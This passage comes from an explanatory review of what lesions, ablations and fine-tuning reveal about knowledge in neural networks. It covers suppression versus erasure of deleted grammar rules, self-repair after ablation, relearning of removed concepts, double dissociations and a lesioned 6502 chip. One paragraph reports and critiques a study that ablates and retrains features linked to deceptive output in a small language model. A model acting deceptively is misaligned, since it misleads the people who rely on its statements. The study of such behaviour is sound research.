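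k^(ℓ/2),

where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, and the root took 5.2 times as long as the lowest level.

The internal representations lasted far longer. Luo and colleagues replaced one kept rule in a sequence with a deleted rule for the same symbol and compared the network's activations for the two versions. The activations stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps than the network took to stop generating deleted rules. A probe gave the same result when tested on sequences with deleted rules. The researchers had trained it to identify symbols using only sequences with kept rules, so it couldn't have learned the deleted rules itself.

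The network also still used the deleted rules to process its input. In one test, most of a sequence used deleted rules, but the final token followed from kept ones. The network predicted that token almost as well as possible until its representations began to decay, and then its predictions got worse.

When the researchers started a sequence with deleted rules and let the network finish it, the network hardly ever used a deleted rule in its half. But its half usually fitted the first half, which means that it could still interpret the deleted rules in the prompt. A test that only checked whether the network used those rules again would have wrongly suggested that they were gone.

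### An order that appears only in the output

Luo and colleagues tracked the representations of the lowest three levels, and all three began to decay at similar times, even though the levels failed one after another in the output, in the same order in every run. Someone who measured only the output might have concluded that the network was losing its knowledge of the hierarchy from the bottom up, when at that point it had lost almost none of that knowledge.

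The researchers suggest that the order reflects the strength of the training signal. Deleting a rule changes next-token probabilities most when the rule is close to the tokens, so training corrects the lowest level first. They derive the formula from a simplified model whose internal features cannot change. But when they restricted the real network in a similar way, its timing matched the unrestricted network's only at the lowest level, so the order of the higher levels is still not fully explained.

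Suppression and erasure also depend differently on the learning rate, η. The training method they used, Adam, makes each step about the same size, roughly η. If the steps keep going in one direction, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions vary at random, many of them cancel out and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

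- d/η for steady movement
- (d/η)² for random movement.

Across three learning rates, the time to suppression followed the first formula, and the time to erasure followed the second. When the learning rate is ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and erasure takes a hundred times as many. This suggests that the new training data train the network to stop using the deleted rules, while the representations of those rules decay because random variation between batches slowly changes the weights.

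Two further experiments support this. In the first, the researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a low level, but the representations decayed exactly as before. In the second, they pulled the weights back towards their original values during fine-tuning. A strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run, but the network stopped generating deleted rules just as quickly.

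The relearning results are harder to interpret. After suppression but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. At the lowest level it was always slower than a new network, which learns that level in very few steps and has no suppression to undo. Judged by relearning speed alone, the network would have seemed to have lost the lowest level when a probe could still read it almost perfectly. After the representations decayed, only the root was still faster to relearn. (These relearning times come from a single run.)

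The probe and the comparison of activations both test whether the network still represents deleted rules similarly to kept ones. They don't fully establish erasure, because the network could in principle have kept a separate record of the deleted rules. But any such record was of little use, since the network could no longer use those rules for prediction and had lost most of its advantage in relearning them.

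### English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small language model, with about 34 million weights, trained on texts in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100. But until about step 100, its activations still distinguished a coherent French sentence from the same sentence with its words shuffled, and relevant French text helped it predict the next English sentence as much as relevant English text did. Both abilities then declined.

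Copies of the model from step 100 recovered their French almost at once when the researchers retrained them on both languages. Copies from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training to relearn French as a model that had learned only English needed to learn it. That English-only model learned French faster than a model with random weights, because the two languages share a lot. If the researchers had compared only with random weights, they would have mistaken this advantage for remaining knowledge of French.

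The results were similar when they kept French instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish, which has a very different grammar. Evidence from larger models is weaker. In two coding models with up to 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to drop certain formatting styles, the gap between suppression and erasure appeared only in some cases.

### Old facts that come back

Earlier work suggested that much apparent forgetting is a failure to use knowledge. A prompt often doesn't state the task, so the model has to infer it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that a fine-tuned model may seem to forget an old task because it now infers a different one. Palit, Draye and colleagues, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), cite the 2023 paper's finding that a different prompt can restore the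 lost ability.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, measured how much a model keeps in such cases. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10. The researchers then retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old people and tested them on the other half. This retraining couldn't teach the model the facts in the test, since one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Even so, accuracy on the untrained half was nearly 100 per cent for copies saved in the first 150 steps and 96 per cent for the copy saved at the end of training.

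The fall to 10 per cent is in accuracy on the first token of each answer, while the recovered 96 per cent is the share of answers that were right in full. A full answer is harder to get right than its first token, so the difference in measurement can't explain the recovery.

Palit and colleagues found a case in which recall of old facts partly returned without any reminder. Their model learned about two groups of invented people. For each kind of fact, such as home town, they split the possible answers at random into two sets, one for each group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers came from the second group's set. The model's recall of the first group collapsed before it learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Its recall of the second group stayed mostly intact.

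During the collapse, the model lost one whole group of facts and kept another. This looks like clear evidence of structured degradation, even though the people in each group shared only a random set of possible answers. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of both groups declined slowly instead.

Recall collapses because the questions all have a similar form, so learning the new facts also shifts the model's activations for the old questions in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift resembles the extra 6 points for tools in the earlier example. When the researchers subtracted the average change in scores from every old fact's scores, recall was almost perfect again, and only the slow decline remained.

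The facts come back because of normalisation, a step that rescales each list of activations to a fixed length. Suppose the part specific to one fact has length 1, and the shared shift, at right angles to it, grows to length 3. After rescaling, the specific part is only 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of the total length. Shrinking the specific parts does no harm while those for the new facts are still wrong. Once the model has learned them, it uses them to tell the new people apart, so training reduces the shift that shrinks them, and the old facts become readable again.

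The same thing happened in OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model, when Palit and colleagues taught it about invented people. But when they taught it the makers of real products, the old facts never came back. The researchers suggest that a product's name gives a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift stays useful. Most of the old facts were still in the model, since removing the strongest single pattern from the change in each weight matrix restored them, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. These results come from one model, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

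The slow decline may be better evidence than the collapse of how facts are related. In the simplified model that the researchers used to explain their results, each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles. Such losses would depend on how similar the facts are, whereas the decay in the grammar experiment seems to come from random movement of the weights and began at about the same time on all three levels. Researchers who want evidence about concepts would therefore have to separate the slow losses from the collapse before looking for a pattern.

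### Compensation without retraining

Self-repair after an ablation happens immediately, without any change to the remaining weights. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer at a time in a language model with seven billion weights while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the model's original answer. Some late MLP blocks, which lower the leading answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score.

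Rushing and Nanda (2024) report the same effect for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next token and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3. They found such self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head even raised the score.

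Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30 per cent of this repair comes from the final normalisation, which needs no backup part. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If removing the head shortens the residual stream by about 2 per cent, normalisation multiplies what is left by 1.02. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part has changed its behaviour.

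*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues more generally that later parts of a network always respond in proportion to changes in their input, and that an ablation is just a large change. On this view, compensation is not a backup that switches on when something breaks. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a gradual response of this kind in the model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, other heads contributed more, and heads that normally hold back copied words did so less and less. By the tenth removal, these heads had almost stopped holding words back, so they could compensate little further.

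Compensation can hide how much a part matters, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main circuit for a task, meaning the parts that seem to contribute most to it. It then looks for parts that seemed weak before but have become important.

Compensation can also make a shared part look specialised. Suppose answers about birds and tools both depend on the same head, but another head can take over for birds. Removing the shared head will harm only the answers about tools, so it will look like a tool head. A researcher can test for this by measuring the head's direct contribution to each answer before removing it. If it contributes as much to answers about birds as to those about tools, the difference in damage comes from the backup head.

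### Concepts that return after retraining

Retraining allows much larger changes. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) taught three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They removed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, then retrained the models. The table gives each model's F1 score on all kinds of names. This score combines how many of the names a model finds with how often its labels are right, and 1 is perfect.

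| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Eight epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

The fast recovery is weak evidence that any knowledge of place names survived the removal. The researchers had taught the models this task in only three epochs, so a model might relearn it in two even if no trace of the earlier training remained. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons also did far more damage than removing the chosen ones, so the chosen neurons were not especially important to that model.

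The concept came back in different parts of the network. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most closely linked to place names fell from 22 to 9 per cent, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began to respond to "Damascus". Lo and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this link, and in DistilGPT2 most neurons kept a similar meaning whether or not they took on place names.

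If the link is real, lesion experiments on retrained networks could be misleading. Suppose a network originally handles place names and nationalities with separate neurons. After someone removes the place-name neurons and retrains the network, the nationality neurons may handle both. Damaging those neurons would then harm both concepts, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two had always shared neurons.

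In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) removed and retrained deceptive behaviour in a small model, DistilGPT-2, ten times. Each cycle removed up to 50 features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, then trained the model on false statements. The features' measured activity on false statements dropped after each removal and came back during each retraining. Over the ten cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that the model's capacity for deception is spread out and entangled with its general language ability.

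The experiment doesn't establish either point. The retraining taught the removed behaviour directly, so the model could have learned it from scratch. Most of the rise in perplexity occurred during retraining, and any model trained repeatedly on 1,000 narrow statements may get worse at ordinary text. Removing random features and then retraining the same way would show how much of the damage had to do with deception. Kapelko lists this control as still to be done.

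Retraining can also create a pattern of loss that the damage didn't produce, as it did in Jarvis and colleagues' linear network, where it repaired broad features and left fine ones impaired. Differences in how often items appear in the retraining data can have the same effect. Suppose a lesion lowers a network's accuracy on common and rare birds by 40 points each, and the retraining data contain ten times as many common birds. The common birds will probably recover first, and anyone who tests the network then will find a selective loss of rare birds. Zheng and colleagues' method of retraining on some items and testing on others helps to avoid this. If the retraining data include none of the tested birds, the network can't recover them through direct practice, and any remaining difference between common and rare birds is more likely to come from the damage.

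## Inferring separate concepts from selective losses

One lesion may harm a network's knowledge of birds more than its knowledge of tools, while another does the reverse. This pattern suggests that the network keeps birds and tools in separate parts, but it may not prove it, even if the researcher tested the network before any retraining, checked that the missing knowledge was not just suppressed, and matched the test items for difficulty and frequency. Neuropsychologists have long made this kind of inference from pairs of patients, and modellers have tested the reasoning by damaging networks whose structure they know.

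### The classical argument

Bullinaria's 2005 review, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and invented words, but only 47 per cent of irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some researchers concluded that the brain has one system for looking up whole words and another for applying pronunciation rules.

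The argument behind such conclusions has five steps:

1. Ability A is better after lesion X than after lesion Y, while ability B is better after Y than after X.
2. If both abilities used a single resource, each lesion would leave a certain amount of it, and having more would never make either ability worse.
3. The lesion that left more of the resource would then leave both abilities at least as good as the other lesion did, which contradicts step 1.
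4. The two abilities therefore don't share a single resource that damage merely depletes.
5. They therefore rest on separate parts.

Step 1 asks for more than an ordinary double dissociation, as these invented scores show.

| Lesion | Birds | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 70% |
| Q | 10% | 30% |
| R | 80% | 20% |
| S | 20% | 80% |

P harms the naming of tools more and Q harms the naming of birds more, so they form a double dissociation. But a single resource can explain both if P is mild, Q is severe, and the network names birds better when it has a lot of the resource and tools better when it has little. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. A single resource can't explain R and S, because R would have to leave more of it than S to account for the scores for birds, and less to account for the scores for tools.

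Steps 1 to 4 are sound if damage affects only the amount of the resource. Step 5 doesn't follow, because two abilities can use more than one resource without having a separate part each. Chater gives several counterexamples in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people digest both foods with the same system, apart from small chemical differences. A blister in one place on the hand may spoil an athlete's javelin throw, and a blister in another place may spoil the shot put, although both events use the whole hand. Bullinaria's example is the visual cortex, where injuries to different places cause blindness in different parts of the visual field, although the cortex forms a continuous map with no natural division into modules.

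### A network that reads words

People also infer the location of damage from the kind of error it causes. Patients with deep dyslexia sometimes read "river" as "ocean", which suggests damage to a system for meaning. But nearly all of these patients also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and most earlier explanations required damage in more than one place to account for both kinds of error.

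Hinton and Shallice (1991) found that a single lesion can cause both kinds of error in a network. *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the network, which had 28 neurons for letters, 40 intermediate neurons and 68 neurons for features of meaning, such as having legs or being made of metal. Another 60 "clean-up" neurons received activity from the meaning neurons and sent activity back to them. The network learned 40 short words, eight from each of five categories, including animals and foods. Hinton and Shallice then removed neurons or connections, or added noise to the weights, in different parts of the network. They counted a word as the network's answer if the pattern on the meaning neurons was close to that word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other word's.

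A damaged network might read "cat" as "dog" (an error of meaning), "cot" (a visual error) or "rat" (both). If it had picked wrong words at random, 18 per cent would have come from the right word's category and 36 per cent would have shared a letter with that word. Damage almost everywhere caused all three kinds of error more often than random answers would. The only exception was removing connections from the meaning neurons to the clean-up neurons. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings relatively more errors of meaning.

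This happens because of the attractors, the stable patterns into which the network's activity settles. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so their letters produce similar patterns at first. The clean-up neurons then move these patterns towards different meanings. Each meaning has a basin of attraction, the set of starting patterns that end up there. Because "cat" and "cot" start from similar patterns, their basins can be next to each other, and the basin for "cat" can also be next to those for other animals. Damage can shift the starting pattern or the edges of the basins, so "cat" may lead to the meaning of "cot" or of another animal.

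An error of meaning is therefore poor evidence that the lesion damaged the part of the network that stores meanings, since damage to the connections from the letters can cause the same error. Plaut and Shallice tried several arrangements of neurons and another training method, and the mixture of errors appeared each time, provided that attractors still worked somewhere after the damaged part.

The network also kept information that didn't show in its answers. When the researchers removed all the connections from the meaning neurons to the clean-up neurons, it read 40 per cent of the words correctly and gave no answer for the rest. For 92 per cent of those words, its activity was still closer to the right category than to any other, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

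After Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up neurons to the meaning neurons, the network read 75 per cent of the food words correctly but no more than 34 per cent of the words in any other category, as if it stored knowledge about food separately. The difference was statistically significant, but it didn't appear after any other lesion, or after the same lesion in another network that started from different random weights. The first network may really have handled food words differently, but the words' meanings can't have been the whole reason, because both networks learned the same meanings.

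### Opposite losses without dedicated parts

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, tested step 5 directly with a related network. The network learned 40 words, some concrete and some abstract, and the concrete words had more features of meaning. Removing connections between the letters and the intermediate neurons mainly harmed performance on the abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up neurons mainly harmed performance on the concrete ones.

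The patient PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while another patient, CAV, read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Each patient was better than the other at one kind of word, so a single depleted resource can't explain both results. By the classical argument, this would mean that separate parts of the brain handle abstract and concrete words.

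Plaut's network used both sets of connections for both concrete and abstract words, but to different degrees. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections, which carry activity around the clean-up loop, because they had more features. They therefore depended less on the direct path from the letters. If the clean-up neurons receive most of a long list of features, they can fill in the few that are missing, but a short list gives them less information for doing this.

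The lesions may have revealed a difference between words with many features and words with few, rather than between concrete and abstract words. The network's only information about concreteness was the features, so abstract words with many features should have behaved like concrete ones. A researcher who tested only ordinary abstract and concrete words would not have noticed this.

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but disputes its importance. He argues that the two locations process the words differently, so opposite losses are no surprise, and that the only disagreement is about whether to call the locations modules. He would rather modellers stopped using the word, since some define a module as innate and sealed off from the rest of the mind and others require neither. This is a fair objection to the title of Plaut's paper. The network did have two parts that a lesion could damage separately,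 so step 4 holds. But neither part was dedicated to abstract or concrete words, so step 5 fails as an argument about concepts.

The network was also small, with only ten neurons in each intermediate and clean-up layer. The opposite deficits were averages across lesions, and a single random lesion in either place could cause either deficit. The averages are therefore better evidence about the two locations than any pair of single lesions.

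### Small networks and large ones

Plaut's network had different pathways that could be damaged. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in networks with one hidden layer and no separate pathways. One of them, with 16 hidden neurons, learned to copy a string of eight binary digits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions.

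The table shows some of the clearest selective losses.

| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden neuron | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different hidden neuron | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Damaging the two single connections produces a nearly perfect double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater found that the crucial neurons and connections had an unusually large influence on the output but no identifiable function on their own. So the dissociation doesn't show that the network has one part for the rule and another for the exceptions, as it would by the classical argument.

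In their fuller study of 1995, Bullinaria reports, the losses that mainly affected the rule disappeared in larger networks, and only the opposite pattern remained, with the exceptions failing first. This happens because each output neuron adds up many contributions, and its answer counts as correct if the sum is far enough from zero in the right direction (Bullinaria uses a threshold of 2.2). Suppose the sum is 10 for a rule string and 4 for an exception. In a large network, removing half of the connections roughly halves both sums, to 5 and 2, so only the exception fails. In a small network, a single connection might contribute 8 of the 10 and nothing to the exception. Removing it would leave sums of 2 and 4, so only the rule string would fail.

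Rule items have larger sums because training on one also improves the others. In Bullinaria's network for reading aloud, training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", while training on "pint" made it worse and training on "comb" hardly affected it. Weight changes for regular words add up, while those for irregular words partly cancel out. The items the network learns first therefore tend to survive the most damage, and explaining this doesn't require a separate part for regular words.

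Bullinaria estimates that a network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of neurons for its task to avoid these artefacts. He recommends checking that each contribution is small compared with the total. Language models need this check too, despite their size, because Qin and colleagues wrecked some of them by removing three neurons.

These results partly restore the classical argument. If large, evenly distributed networks always lose exceptions first, a network that loses the rule first must be organised differently. But Bullinaria later got such networks to lose the rule first by making the exceptions more frequent in training. Frequent items survive damage better, which explains why Marchman (1993) found that irregular past tenses survived better than regular ones. Her network was trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often.

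Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, with the irregular items appearing about 30 times as often. Light damage mostly harmed the regular items, and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. The amount of damage at which this switch happened differed between removing neurons and removing connections. By choosing the right amount of each, he obtained a double dissociation that satisfies step 1, in a fully distributed network with no separate parts. This result requires two kinds of damage and a careful balance between frequency and regularity. Such a balance is plausible in language, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or disappear, leaving mostly common ones. Researchers can guard against the problem by comparing only lesions of the same kind and measuring the effects of each over a range of severities.

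### The tails of a bell curve

Even lesions of the same kind and severity can produce a double dissociation by chance. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to form English plurals and past tenses. They then damaged the trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3 per cent of its connections.

The scores for each kind of word formed a rough bell curve, with most lesions doing moderate harm and a few doing very little or a great deal. The scores for different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared irregular nouns and harmed regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argue that patients in published case studies may be like these extreme cases, because doctors see many people with head injuries and write up the unusual ones.

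Small numbers of items account for some of this variation. The intact network got only 20 irregular nouns right. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving a lesion, about 44 of the 1,065 lesions would spare at least 15 or destroy at least 15. But the network also got about 800 regular verbs right. If those had failed independently, their score would rarely have been more than 5 percentage points from its average. The damage to them actually ranged from slight to severe, so many of them must have failed together, presumably because they share connections, such as those that produce the "-ed" ending.

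Chance determined which connections each lesion removed, but not which words depended on them, so the tails of the bell curve can contain real information about how words share parts of the network. To extract it, a researcher would have to check which words tend to fail together across all 1,065 lesions, instead of picking two extreme lesions. Juola and Plunkett expect that occasional lesions would single out any group of words, even one with nothing meaningful in common. If random groups of the same size vary as much as the regular verbs do, the variation is not evidence that regular verbs share anything.

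Their argument is weakest for regular and irregular verbs, the comparison that matters most in debates about grammar. Extreme double dissociations were easy to find for every other pair of word types, but hardly any lesions caused a severe loss of regular verbs while sparing irregular ones, though milder cases did occur. This agrees with Bullinaria and Chater's finding that it is hard to make a network lose regular items before irregular ones.

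The bell curve also doesn't explain opposite losses that persist in averages over many lesions, because averaging largely cancels out the extremes on both sides. This objection therefore doesn't apply to Plaut's average results, in which removing random connections in one place harmed abstract words more and removing them in another place harmed concrete words more.

### Lesions in a machine that people understand

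*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes an experiment in which chance and size play no part. Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, so anyone can check a conclusion about it. Jonas and Kording simulated each of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up the chip. They removed the transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

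Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and in some cases only one. If removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two results form as clean a double dissociation as possible. The simulated chip has no random variation, so the results would be the same every time.

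Each transistor helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two digits, rather than representing a particular game. Different games presumably use these operations in different ways. The chip does have separate parts, such as its arithmetic unit and its registers, which hold numbers temporarily, but sorting the lesion results by game doesn't reveal them.

The obvious name for a damaged part can therefore be wrong even when the selective loss is real, repeatable and large. For example, a researcher who tested only ambulances and birds might have called the trade-sign neuron in Zhou and colleagues' image classifier an ambulance neuron.

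Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for example by having the chip repeat the same calculation at every step. For a network, this means using tests that differ in only one respect. Two questions about a robin could have the same form and length, with one requiring knowledge that it is a bird and the other requiring only the colour of its breast. It also helps to try tasks that were not used to find the damaged component. A transistor that seems specific to *Donkey Kong* after tests on three games may also be necessary for a fourth.

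Some of the harmless transistors may have functions that none of the three games uses, or that matter only after the game has started. Likewise, if removing a neuron doesn't affect any test, the network may still use it for something the tests left out.

The chip is an imperfect model of a neural network. Nearly half of its transistors were essential to every game, but most networks can lose many single neurons without much harm. This redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret in networks than in the chip, because a part can contribute to an ability without being necessary for it.

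### A ladder of conclusions

A researcher who finds a selective loss of abilities involving birds can draw several conclusions, some much stronger than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and each one needs the evidence in its own row and in all the rows above it.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This part matters for naming birds here. | Removing it does more harm than removing random parts of the same size, and the harm remains when its average output replaces its normal output. |
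| It matters more for birds than for tools. | The difference recurs across many items and repeated lesions, and difficulty and frequency don't explain it. |
| Birds and tools don't depend on one shared resource. | Damage of the same kind to another part has the opposite effect, and each ability is better after one lesion than after the other. |
| The part handles birds, and not something that usually goes with them. | The number of features per item doesn't explain the loss. Removing the part also harms birds that lack any other suspected property and spares other things that have it, including in new tests. |
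| The network has the concept of a bird as a unit. | The same part supports many different uses of the concept, and changing its activity changes all of them in the expected way. |

Hinton and Shallice's food effect reaches only the second row, and only for one network. Plaut's average results reach the third row but not the fourth, because the number of features explains the losses without requiring a separate part of the network for abstract words. The transistor results also reach the third row but not the fourth.

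When damage to part of a network impairs its recognition of birds, the researcher has to rule out other explanations before concluding that the part represents birds. If the part detects feathers, removing it should also harm recognition of a feather duster and leave recognition of a plucked chicken relatively unaffected. If it detects animals against the sky, removing it should harm recognition of a bat in flight but not of a penguin on the ice. The likely alternatives differ from network to network, so no standard set of tests will be enough. Ruling out many alternatives makes the conclusion more credible but doesn't prove it.

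The last row requires evidence that removal alone can't provide. Damage to the concept of a bird should impair naming birds in pictures, answering written questions about them and applying new facts to them. If the network has learned that robins have a certain enzyme, it should be less likely after the damage to conclude that sparrows have it too. Conversely, adding the part's activity while the network processes a picture of an unfamiliar animal should make it more likely to answer that the animal lays eggs and has a beak. If each use of the concept depends on a different part, the network may have separate habits concerning birds rather than a single concept.

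The controls for selective edits still apply. The birds should be easier to remove than a matched random set of items, and the result should recur in separately trained networks.

A unit can be spread across many neurons. In the linear network that learned about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants was a single mode spread across all 16 hidden neurons. Deleting half of them at random weakened every mode, so it would not have shown that this distinction was separate. If a researcher instead subtracts only the animal-plant mode from the network's activity and leaves every neuron in place, the outputs for "moves" and "has roots" become 0.5 for all four items. The network can then no longer tell animals from plants, but it still separates the canary from the salmon, with outputs for "flies" of 0.75 and −0.25. A researcher who had only removed neurons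 might have wrongly concluded that the network had no concept distinguishing animals from plants.
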